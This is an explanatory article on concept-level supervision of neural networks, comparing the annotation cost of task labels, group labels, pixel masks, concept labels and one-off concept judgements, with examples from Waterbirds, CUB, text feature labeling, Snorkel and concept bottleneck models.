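# Concept-level supervision of neural networks and what it saves in annotation

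## What counts as feedback on a concept, and how its cost is counted

A neural network learns to classify images from photographs that people have labeled with the right answer, called the *task label*. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match those labels, but it does not determine which properties of a photograph the network uses. The network can rely on any property that goes with the right answer, even one that a person would not accept as a reason. Concept-level supervision is a family of methods for correcting a network at the level of these properties, or *concepts*, such as a curved beak, a wing pattern or a background of water. It could reduce annotation work because one concept can appear in thousands of photographs, and a single piece of feedback about it might apply to all of them. Whether it does depends on the kind of feedback, and researchers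 use the same name for two quite different kinds.

### A bird classifier that relies on water

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds contain water, so the network can do well in training by detecting water and ignoring the bird. It will then classify a gull on a lawn as a landbird. Water is a *confound* here, a feature that correlates with the task label in the training data but not once the network is in use. A feature that is a confound in one task can be harmless in another. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of snow, which is good evidence for the class "winter" but bad evidence for telling dogs from wolves.

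Experiments on this problem often use the same image collections. One is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* and which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a certain colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels are noisy because a single annotator made them for each image.

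Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting the birds out of the CUB photographs, pasting them onto scenes of water or land, and reducing the 200 species to two labels, waterbird and landbird. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

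CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, according to *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022). The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the confound. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

Such a classifier can still have high average accuracy, because the images that would expose its fault are rare. Researchers therefore split the images into groups, one for each combination of class and confound, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The image counts in the table below are the real counts for Waterbirds, from the dataset appendix of *Mind the GAP* (2024), but the accuracies are invented for illustration.

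| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 96% |

This classifier's average accuracy is 97.2% if each group is weighted by its share of the training images, but 87.0% if every test image counts equally. The second average is lower because the test set has as many landbirds on water as on land. Worst-group accuracy is 60% either way. These figures are invented but close to real results. Sagawa and colleagues, who weight their averages by the training proportions, trained a network in the ordinary way and obtained 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds. On CelebA they obtained 94.8% and 41.1%, the latter below the 50% expected from random guessing. Worst-group accuracy changes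 in large steps when the group is small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so one image moves that group's accuracy by more than half a point. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses the measure on both datasets.

### Ways to correct the classifier

One remedy is to collect more task labels. Labeling more photographs from the same source helps slowly, because the label "waterbird" on a duck in a pond doesn't show whether it refers to the duck or the pond. The informative images are waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 photographs. At that rate, getting a thousand more would take about 86,000 new photographs. Another option is to deliberately collect images in which bird and background don't go together. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) object in *Clarify* that such remedies need annotation on a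 scale comparable to the original training data.

A *group label* marks, for one image, which combination of class and confound it belongs to. With group labels in hand, Sagawa and colleagues changed what training aims at. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all images. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, computes the average loss $L_g$ separately for each group $g$ and minimises the largest of them:

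$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. The rare group can no longer disappear in the average. The labels were not enough by themselves, however. Under standard settings worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed at 41.1%, exactly where it had been without group labels, because the network could fit every training image perfectly and the largest loss was already near zero. It reached 86.7% once the experimenters added a much stronger penalty on large weights. The groups did not have to be exact, either. With "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, and four irrelevant attributes thrown in, the figure was still 78.9%.

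A *pixel mask* marks which pixels of one image are relevant to its label. In the scheme that Bontempelli and colleagues take as the general pattern, the mask $m$ is 1 on the relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and training adds a penalty

$$\lVert (1-m)\odot r \rVert^2$$

where $r$ measures how strongly the predicted probability of the right class responds to each pixel and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A response to the water raises the penalty, and a response to the bird does not. But in the next photograph the bird sits in another corner, and the first mask is no help there. Somebody has to draw a new one.

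A *concept label* records whether one concept, such as water, a curved beak or webbed feet, is present in one image. Concept labels are mainly used to train concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then predict the task label from those concepts alone. The labels train the model to recognise beaks and feet, but not to ignore water. That correction is made by leaving water off the list of concepts.

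Task labels, group labels, pixel masks and concept labels are *example-level supervision*, because each one applies to a single image. A *concept judgement* is one statement about a concept that applies to every example, such as "ignore the water". In Clarify, a system by Lee and colleagues, a person types a phrase like "water background" to describe where the classifier goes wrong. In ProtoPDebug, a system by Bontempelli and colleagues, a person inspects and then approves or rejects a *part-prototype*, which is a learned vector that stands for an image part and activates when a similar part appears.

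### One name for two kinds of annotation

The phrase "concept-level supervision" can refer to verdicts on part-prototypes or to concept labels, sometimes within a single paper. Bontempelli and colleagues use it for the verdicts, which they call cheap to collect. They also use it when they suggest steering a network towards desirable concepts as concept bottleneck models do, which requires concept labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, use it for concept labels and count the "enormous human cost" of producing them as a limitation of the whole approach. These claims about cost seem contradictory if the two kinds of feedback are confused, but each has some support.

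With $N$ images and $K$ concepts, labelling every concept in every image takes $N \times K$ labels, while judging each concept once takes $K$ judgements. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann et al., 2026), a survey of concept bottleneck models, separates concept semantics (which concepts a model should use and what they mean) from concept grounding (how the model detects them in the data). Concept labels supply grounding, one image at a time. A judgement such as "ignore the water" is about which concepts should count, and it assumes the model can already detect them. Neither can replace the other, because half a million correct labels for water do not imply that water is irrelevant to identifying the species, and an instruction to ignore water does not teach a network to recognise it.

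### The count for 10,000 images

Take a dataset of 10,000 images and a list of 50 concepts. Suppose a person judges each concept after viewing five images, the number Bontempelli and colleagues used for bird photographs.

| What people supply | Rule | 10,000 images | 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels | $N$ | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Further group labels, one confound | $N$ | 10,000 | 20,000 |
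| Further concept labels | $N \times K$ | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Concept judgements | $K$ | 50 | 50 |
| Image views behind the judgements | $5 \times K$ | 250 | 250 |

Every method here needs the task labels, so the counts in the other rows are added to them. Concept labels multiply the annotation work by fifty-one. Judgements add 250 views, and that number stays the same if the dataset doubles. Bontempelli and colleagues showed ten images per part-prototype for chest X-rays, which would raise the count to 500 views, and a second round of inspection after retraining would double either figure. Even with 1,000 views, there would be 500 concept labels for every view.

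The figure of 250 assumes that the model already detects the fifty concepts. This is plausible for confounds in a network with part-prototypes, because a confound can influence the output only if some part-prototype responds to it. An ordinary network has no list of part-prototypes to inspect. Clarify instead uses a detector based on CLIP, a *vision-language model* that scores how well a text fits an image. Where no detector exists, someone has to train one, which again requires concept labels.

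A person must also be able to recognise each concept from five images with a highlighted region. Bontempelli and colleagues concede that debugging becomes difficult if the concepts a model has learned are not understandable, and suggest extra supervision to guide it towards understandable ones.

A training method also has to turn the verdict into a change in the network, which is not trivial. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) tried simply setting the weights of rejected part-prototypes to zero, and the network lost 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. When they instead retrained the last layer with a penalty on those weights, the network lost much less accuracy, but the rejected part-prototypes kept some of their influence.

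### Annotations, minutes, expertise, images

The number of annotations is the easiest measure of cost but also the least reliable, because it depends on what counts as one annotation. CUB has labels for 312 attributes on each of 11,788 images, or about 3.7 million labels. Wah and colleagues collected them with a form of 28 questions per image, each covering a group of attributes such as the possible colours of the belly, so the annotators answered about 330,000 questions. Counting labels therefore gives a total eleven times larger than counting questions for the same work. A well-designed form would similarly reduce the count for the 500,000 concept labels above. A pixel mask counts as one annotation however long it takes to draw.

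Counting minutes measures effort better than counting phrases, but the result depends on the task. The 26 non-experts in the user study by Lee and colleagues spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. They cite an earlier finding that annotators took 4.4 minutes to produce 100 high-quality labels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 10.2 minutes on K-MNIST, its counterpart with Japanese characters. At the MNIST rate, an annotator could produce about 61 labels in 2.7 minutes and would need more than seven hours for 10,000. Writing a phrase or two about a classifier's failures therefore takes much longer than giving one or two labels, but far less time than labelling a dataset. The comparison is loose because the labelling rate comes from digits rather than birds, and because the times in the user study varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes.

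It also matters whether the time counted is the annotator's or the computer's. Donnelly and colleagues tested their method, Proto-RSet, on a network trained on bird photographs to which they had added coloured squares as confounds. They asked 31 lay participants to remove the part-prototypes that focused on the squares. The participants removed 80.8 on average and had a corrected network after 33.6 minutes, or about 25 seconds per removal. The experimenters then gave the same removals to ProtoPDebug, so the number of annotations was identical, but computing took 93.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 for Proto-RSet. An annotator who wants to see the effect of one correction before making the next has to wait through that computing time. If the annotator instead submits all the verdicts at once and leaves, the two methods take about the same amount of their time.

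The cost of a minute of annotation depends on the expertise it requires. Anyone can reject an orange square, but deciding whether a patch of a chest X-ray shows disease or a trace of the scanner takes medical training. Bontempelli and colleagues accordingly claim that the work is easy only for users who are "sufficiently expert and motivated". An hour of a radiologist's time may well cost more than several hours of crowd work, so a method that needs fewer annotations can still be more expensive.

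All of these counts can be checked against the number of images inspected. An annotator looks at one image to give a task label. To write a phrase in Clarify, a user compares images that the classifier got right with images that it got wrong, which must already have been labelled. Counting phrases omits both the inspection and the earlier labelling.

### How far a verdict reaches

The argument for concept judgements is that they carry over to examples nobody has examined. Bontempelli and colleagues give the example of a blue square that appears in every training image of one bird species. The square is a confound in any image, so rejecting it once can replace drawing masks on many images. The rejection also applies to future photographs, and a training method that stores it can stop the network from learning the same confound again.

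Lee and colleagues also argue that much of what people know about recognising birds is tacit. Few people could write down every feature a good classifier should use, but most can say what has gone wrong when they see several mistakes together. A classifier that works tolerably well has only a few consistent failures, which suggests that feedback about what to ignore will scale better than a full specification of what to use.

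The argument against concept-level feedback is that a careless judgement affects all 10,000 images, whereas a careless pixel mask affects only one. The judgement also acts on the concept as the model represents it, which may not be the concept the person has in mind. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a single part-prototype may represent several concepts at once. If a prototype responds to both water and webbed feet, a person who rejects it because of the water also discards the feet. Describing concepts in words does not remove the risk. Lee and colleagues found that a sound description could still sort the images badly because of the user's choice of words or the limits of CLIP. Sinha and Zhang report experiments in which a concept bottleneck model kept predicting a concept after the experimenters covered the part of the image that showed it, so the score named for that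 concept depended on something else.

A verdict on a concept can be wrong even when it looks right. Donnelly and colleagues inspected a network for classifying skin lesions and found that 10 of its 21 part-prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another part-prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tenth also appeared confounded, but when they forced its removal along with the rest, accuracy fell to 57.9%. It may have picked up a real medical feature that non-experts could not see. Alternatively, the test photographs may contain the same confound as the training photographs, in which case the verdict was correct and the original accuracy overstated how good the network was. Accuracy on that test set is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

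## Marking relevant words and codes instead of labelling records

Researchers in text classification tried judging a feature once and applying that judgement to every document long before anyone used the idea to correct image networks. Words suit this approach well because a person can recognise a word at a glance, the same word appears in thousands of documents, and a statement such as "*puck* indicates hockey" holds for nearly all of them. Experimenters can also measure the saving by comparing how long people take to judge a word with how long they take to label a document.

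### Marking words while labelling documents

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) made the earliest timed comparison, in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*. They added questions about words to *active learning*, in which the program chooses the next document for a person to label, usually the one whose class is least certain. After labelling a document, the person also sees up to ten words or short phrases and marks those that would help to tell the topic from others, without having to say which class each one points to.

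A classifier most needs people to mark relevant words at the start, when few articles are labelled. One collection of news articles has 33,378 different words and phrases, and a handful of labelled articles gives almost no evidence about which of them matter. For example, articles about Hurricane Mitch and Hurricane George share words like "storm" and "damage". The word "Mitch" occurs in 42% of the articles about the first hurricane and in none about the second, and a person could have marked it as relevant without reading any of them.

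Eight people, six of them graduate students, took part in the user study. For each of five topics, the experimenters used the full set of labels to compute the 20 most informative words, mixed them with less informative ones and showed them one at a time. The participants then labelled fifteen documents per topic. On average, they took 2.82 seconds per word and 14.31 seconds per document, about five times as long. They found 65% of the informative words, and 58% of the words they marked were informative. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 38% and 35% on the same two measures.

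The participants nevertheless rated words as slightly harder to judge than documents, and some of their mistakes came from missing context. One participant rejected "ct" as a sign of articles about company earnings and realised only when reading the articles later that it stood for cents. Another, with no background in finance, often confused articles on earnings with articles on acquisitions, yet missed only six of the 20 informative words. She could tell, for example, that "shares" would help to separate the topics.

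To use the marks in training, Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the counts of every marked word by ten and left the other counts unchanged. Suppose one word occurs once in a document of class A and twice in a document of class B, and another word does the reverse. The two words are equally informative, so a linear classifier gives them weights of equal size. If the person marks only the first word, its weight becomes ten times as large as the other's. The unmarked word still has some influence, which is sensible because people miss many informative words.

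The experimenters replayed the judgements from the user study instead of putting people in the training loop, so that they could repeat each run many times. The table gives the F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of documents assigned to the topic that belong there) and recall (the share of the topic's documents that the classifier finds).

| Topic | 7 documents | 7 documents and words | 22 documents | 22 documents and words |
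|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Ten news events (average) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Marking words improves every score, but it also takes more work. At the speeds measured in the user study, labelling seven documents takes about 100 seconds. Each run begins with two labelled documents and asks about words after each of the next five, so a person would judge up to 50 words, which adds at most 141 seconds. Labelling 22 documents and no words takes 315 seconds and gives a better score than seven documents with words in four of the six rows. With four or five minutes available, marking words has a large advantage for Hurricane Mitch, where one name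 is enough to identify the topic, and a doubtful one for most of the other topics. The last row is also weaker evidence about human annotators, because the experimenters took its words from written descriptions of the events.

Most of the benefit came in the first ten rounds of questions. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) later combined labels on words with labels on documents in a system that retrains fast enough for a person to work with it in real time.

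### Saying which class a word indicates

When people only mark a word as relevant, the classifier has to learn from labelled documents which class the word indicates. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, also asked people which class each word indicated, and could then train a classifier without any labelled documents.

Their method takes a large set of unlabelled documents $U$ and a classifier that gives each document $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every class $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. For each word $k$ that a person has assigned to a class, the program collects the $C_k$ documents that contain it and averages the predictions:

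$$\tilde p_\theta(y \mid x_k>0) = \frac{1}{C_k}\sum_{x \in U,\; x_k>0} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x_k$ is the number of times the word occurs in document $x$. Training pulls this average towards a target distribution $\hat p$. It does so by maximising

$$O(\theta) = -\sum_{k \in K} D\big(\hat p(y \mid x_k>0)\,\big\|\,\tilde p_\theta(y \mid x_k>0)\big) - \sum_j \frac{\theta_j^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $K$ is the set of words with an assigned class, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and $\sigma$ sets how strongly the last term penalises large weights. The name *generalised expectation* refers to the terms in the first sum, which score an expectation (an average prediction) instead of the prediction for any single document.

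Take the word "puck" in a collection of posts about baseball and hockey. A person assigns it to hockey, and the program sets the target at 90% hockey and 10% baseball. If the classifier's predictions for posts containing "puck" currently average 60% hockey, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 \approx 0.23 \text{ nats,}$$

a nat being the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. Raising the average to 80% would reduce the divergence to 0.04, and at 90% it would be zero. If the average overshot to 99%, the divergence would rise again to 0.14. The target applies to the average, so a baseball post that mentions a puck in passing can still count as a baseball post.

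The program could meet this target by giving "puck" a very large weight and ignoring every other word, but then it couldn't classify posts that don't contain "puck". The last term of the objective discourages this by penalising the squares of the weights, so a single weight of 2 adds twice the penalty of two weights of 1. Since "goal" often occurs in the same posts as "puck", giving both words a moderate weight meets the target with a smaller penalty, and the classifier learns a weight for "goal" even though nobody assigned that word a class. When Druck and colleagues removed this effect by allowing weights only on the words that had a class, the F1 score for baseball and hockey fell from 0.915 to 0.853.

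The experimenters applied the 90% figure to every word as a rule of thumb. They doubted that people could estimate such percentages accurately, and concluded from their results that precise targets were probably unnecessary. The choice of words to present matters more. When the program used the true labels to pick 50 candidate words for baseball and hockey, a classifier trained on labelled documents needed about 200 of them to do equally well. It needed about 40 when the program picked the words by grouping those that occur together, which requires no labels. In those comparisons, a program with access to the labels also stood in for the annotator.

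In the timed experiment, three people judged 100 words and 100 documents for each of three tasks: telling posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, medicine from space, and baseball from hockey. They could discard any word or document they found ambiguous. They judged the words first, so that any familiarity they gained would help them label the documents. Judging a word was on average 3.7 times faster than labelling a document. One participant's word judgements produced a better IBM and Mac classifier after 30 seconds than their document labels did after 12 minutes. Another participant's word judgements produced a baseball and hockey classifier with 90% accuracy after 90 seconds, when the classifier trained on documents was still near 50%, the level of guessing.

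Those are the most striking cases. Averaged over all participants and tasks, final accuracy was only 1.0% higher with words, so words mainly helped people get a usable classifier sooner. Part of the early gap may come from the method that Druck and colleagues used for the labelled documents, because its accuracy jumped erratically from one half-minute to the next. The size of the speed-up remains uncertain because there were only three participants and two of them supplied the striking cases, although its direction agrees with the earlier study.

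### Building a concept out of codes

A single word rarely captures a whole concept. Health records list thousands of narrow codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, while a doctor thinks in broader terms, such as whether the patient has anxiety. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) proposed building such concepts from codes, with a person judging which codes belong to which concept.

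Their model stores the definitions in a table $A$ with one row per feature and one column per concept. The entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $i$ belongs to concept $j$ and 0 otherwise. If $x_i$ is the number of times feature $i$ occurs in a record, then the concept's value for that record is

$$c_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_i A_{ij}\,x_i \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a concept is present as soon as any one of its linked features is. A logistic regression, which adds up one weight per concept and turns the sum into a probability, then predicts the task label from the concepts alone. This makes the model a kind of concept bottleneck model, but one whose concepts a person can read as lists.

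Suppose a record contains two prescriptions of lorazepam, a sedative, and no diagnosis of generalised anxiety. If "anxiety" is linked only to the diagnosis, its value for this patient is 0. Once a person accepts the link to lorazepam, this patient's sum is 2 and the value becomes 1, as it does for everyone else with such a prescription. But some people take lorazepam for seizures, and accepting the link marks them as anxious too.

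The person begins by naming one feature for each concept, which is easy compared with recalling every drug and code that might belong there. The program then goes through the concepts in turn, and for each of them repeats the following steps a fixed number of times:

1. It proposes a link between the concept and a feature that it has not yet tried.
2. The person accepts or rejects the link.
3. If the person accepts, the program enters the link in the table and refits the logistic regression. After a rejection the table stays as it was.

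Two scores determine the proposal. The *predictive score* of a feature is the accuracy the model would reach if the link were added, with the regression weights held fixed. The *acceptance score* estimates how likely the person is to agree. It is high for features that tend to occur in the same records as those the person has accepted for the concept, and low for features that tend to occur with rejected ones. The program keeps the 5% of untried features with the highest predictive scores, roughly 50 or 60 in these experiments, and proposes the one with the highest acceptance score.

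The two scores work better together than either does alone. Insomnia and anxiety may have similar effects on psychiatric outcomes, so a program guided only by prediction would keep proposing insomnia codes for the anxiety concept, which the person would keep rejecting. A program guided only by acceptance finds near-synonyms of the starting feature and then has no basis for choosing the next proposal. It would have trouble with a concept like diabetes, whose two main types affect different patients and have different codes. On artificial data with both difficulties, Lage and Doshi-Velez obtained concepts that were correct for 99.4% of records with the combined rule, 97.8% with prediction alone and 89.2% with acceptance alone. On the review data, each proposal took about two seconds to compute, so the person would hardly have to wait between answers.

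They tested the method on two real datasets. One contains 7,496 restaurants with counts of 1,228 words from their reviews, and the task is to tell highly rated restaurants from poorly rated ones. The other contains the records of 9,802 patients with depression, described by 989 codes, and the task is to predict whether a patient will receive an antipsychotic drug within a year of the first antidepressant. In both datasets half the examples belong to each class, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The restaurant data had three concepts and the patient data four, with ten proposals for each concept, which required 30 answers for the restaurants and 40 for the patients.

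For comparison, they trained a separate classifier for each concept on concept labels, using active learning to choose which records to label. They also tried a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. A person steers it by saying whether a word is typical of a topic. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained directly on the words or codes to show what accuracy was possible without concepts.

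| Method | Reviews: task accuracy | Reviews: concept accuracy | Patients: task accuracy | Patients: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting links | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Labelling records with concepts | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Topic model | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Random forest, no concepts | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

Judging links produced more accurate concepts than labelling records did, by 9.5 points on the reviews and 18 points on the patients. Task accuracy improved by less than three points on both. For the concept "positive food texture", the best run with links ended with the words "juicy", "moist" and "creamy", while the classifier trained on labelled reviews gave its largest weights to "creamy", "macdonalds", "shift", "addition" and "perhaps".

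The feedback in this experiment was simulated. The first author wrote a list of words or codes for each concept, with advice from a psychiatrist for the patient data, and the simulated user accepted every proposal on the list without hesitation or mistakes. The lists also served as the true definitions of the concepts, which favours a method that looks for lists. The link method has a built-in rule that any one word on the list is enough, while a classifier trained on labelled records has to learn this from examples. Whether a patient is anxious depends on more than the presence of a code, and the experiment didn't test the method against a doctor's diagnosis.

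However, the comparison counts answers rather than minutes, which probably understates the saving. Deciding whether a patient suffers from anxiety means reading through that patient's records, which Lage and Doshi-Velez point out takes much longer than labelling an image. They measured no times themselves and relied on the 2006 study for the claim that judging features is faster. They also left open how accurately people would answer, since a link can seem reasonable and still make the concept worse. Another drawback is that a few short lists discard most of what the reviews contain, and the random forest led by 15.5 points on the reviews.

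### Writing rules that label documents

A person can also state the connection between words and classes as a small program. The system in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) uses such programs, called *labelling functions*, which take an example and return a label or abstain. One function checks whether the word "causes" stands between the names of a chemical and a disease, and if so, which name comes first. The functions overlap and contradict one another, so Snorkel estimates the reliability of each from their pattern of agreements and disagreements, combines their outputs into probable labels and trains an ordinary classifier on those. In a user study, researchers who could program in Python spent a day learning the system and writing functions to find married couples in news articles, with two and a half hours reserved for the writing. Their classifiers reached an average F1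 score of 30.4 out of 100, while the comparison classifiers averaged 20.9. Each comparison classifier was trained on about 2,500 hand labels, the number crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds per label. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and six of the 14 who wrote functions did worse than the classifiers trained on hand labels.

Language models can now write these functions, which shifts the person's job towards checking them. In *DALL*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), the model proposes phrases and rules that a person can adopt with one click. In a study of 36 participants, all with a background in computer science, they report comparable or higher accuracy in substantially less time than with Snorkel or with labelling one text at a time. Rules from a language model still need checking, because some assign wrong labels, as *Refining Labeling Functions with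 Limited Labeled Data* (2025) found. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, add that such rules often depend on superficial keywords. Their system supplements keyword rules with other kinds and filters them using a small set of labelled examples. Its rules covered 98.9% of the texts on average, against 78.6% to 95.1% for earlier automatic methods. A language model can also label every document directly, without rules. This cost $254.42 with GPT-4o in the experiments for *Refining Labeling Functions*, which considers that prohibitive, although the same sum would buy only about 17 hours of annotation at $15 an hour. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) raises a more lasting objection, that direct labelling doesn't produce a program that a person can inspect, correct and reuse.

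### Why the features need names

All of these methods depend on features that keep their meaning from one example to the next. In a table of word counts, the column for "puck" refers to the same word in every document, so one judgement about that column applies to all the documents. An image classifier's input features are usually the brightness or colour at each position. The pixel in row 40 and column 60 may show a beak in one photograph and water in the next, so an annotator can't decide once for all images whether it belongs to the concept "curved beak".

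Even words can change meaning with context. "Ct" stands for cents in a report on earnings and could stand for something else in a medical record. Under the rule that any linked word is enough, a review complaining that the chips were "not crispy" counts as praise for their texture. Li and colleagues deal with this by letting a rule refer to two phrases in sequence, so that "not" followed by "agree with" indicates opposition. A person can notice and describe such exceptions in text but can hardly do so with pixels.

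Accompanying text can sometimes provide labels for images. Ratner and colleagues wrote labelling functions for radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, used them to label the X-rays, and trained a classifier that takes only the images as input. It scored 72.0 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 76.2 for a classifier trained on hand labels. The labelling functions use only the text of the reports, so they can't label an X-ray that doesn't have one.

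## Labelling every concept on every image: concept bottleneck models

Pixels, unlike words, have no fixed meaning, so an image network has to learn to detect a concept before a person can give feedback on it. The most direct way to teach it is to label every training image with the concepts it shows. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on such labels in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which gave this type of model its name. A concept bottleneck model predicts the task label only from its predicted concepts, so a person who spots a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction.

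### From image to concepts to task label

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ takes an image $x$ and returns $K$ scores, one for each concept, such as "curved beak" or "black wings". A label predictor $f$ takes those scores and returns the task label. The prediction is $f(g(x))$, so $f$ gets information about the image only through the $K$ scores. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary image network into such a model by resizing one layer to $K$ units and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. People supply concept labels only for training, because the model predicts the concepts itself once in use.

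Training needs $N$ images, each with a task label $y$ and concept labels $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- *Independent* training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the task label from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the predictions of $g$, including the wrong ones.
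- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{K}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c^{(i)}_j\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the task label, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. With $\lambda=0$, the concept labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary network. A very large $\lambda$ approximates sequential training.

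Suppose $g$ often confuses a red belly with a reddish-brown one. Under independent training, $f$ relies on the distinction as if it were always right. Sequential training lets $f$ learn to give it little weight. Joint training also lets the task loss change what the "red belly" score responds to. This may help identify the species, but the score may no longer match what a person means by a red belly.

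### Correcting one concept

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model tells waterbirds from landbirds using three concepts. Its linear final layer multiplies each concept's predicted value by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. The model turns the total $s$ into a probability of "waterbird" with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input is a photograph of a duck on a lawn, and the concept predictor has missed the duck's webbed feet.

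| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Flat bill | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Talons | −3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | −0.8 | 2.8 |

A total of −0.8 corresponds to a probability of 31%, so the model classifies the duck as a landbird. A person then changes "webbed feet" from 0.1 to 1. The total rises by the weight times the size of the error, $4\times0.9=3.6$, and the probability becomes 94%. If the person had raised "flat bill" from 0.7 to 1, the total would have risen by only 0.6 and the probability to 45%, so the model would still have classified the duck as a landbird. A correction therefore changes the total most when the concept is badly wrong and has a large weight.

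The correction changes the answer for this duck but doesn't change the network. If the next photograph shows another duck on a lawn, the model may miss the feet again, and someone would have to correct it again. Test-time correction is therefore example-level work, even though the person is correcting concepts. Koh and colleagues left open how a model might learn from corrections, and later methods such as CBDebug retrain the bottleneck on a person's judgments.

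### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first is to predict the severity of arthritis, on a four-step scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays from 4,172 patients. Its ten concepts, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, are signs that radiologists use to decide on the grade. The second task is to identify the 200 bird species in CUB from 112 attributes. In another test, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. Robins, for example, might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

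| Model | X-rays: error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds, backgrounds shuffled: wrong species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The error in grade is the root mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones. On the X-rays, every bottleneck model did at least as well as the standard network. On the birds, the joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network, and the other two were further behind.

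Concept labels can also be used without a bottleneck. When Koh and colleagues trained a standard network to predict the concepts as a side task, its error rate on the birds was 16.2%, the lowest of any model they compared. Opsahl (2026) also reports in *Hybrid Concept-based Models* that models trained on both concept and task labels can be more accurate than standard networks. But if the predicted task label doesn't depend only on the predicted concepts, correcting a concept may have little or no effect on it. Opsahl demonstrates a related weakness with an algorithm that alters an image so that the predicted class changes while the predicted concepts stay the same.

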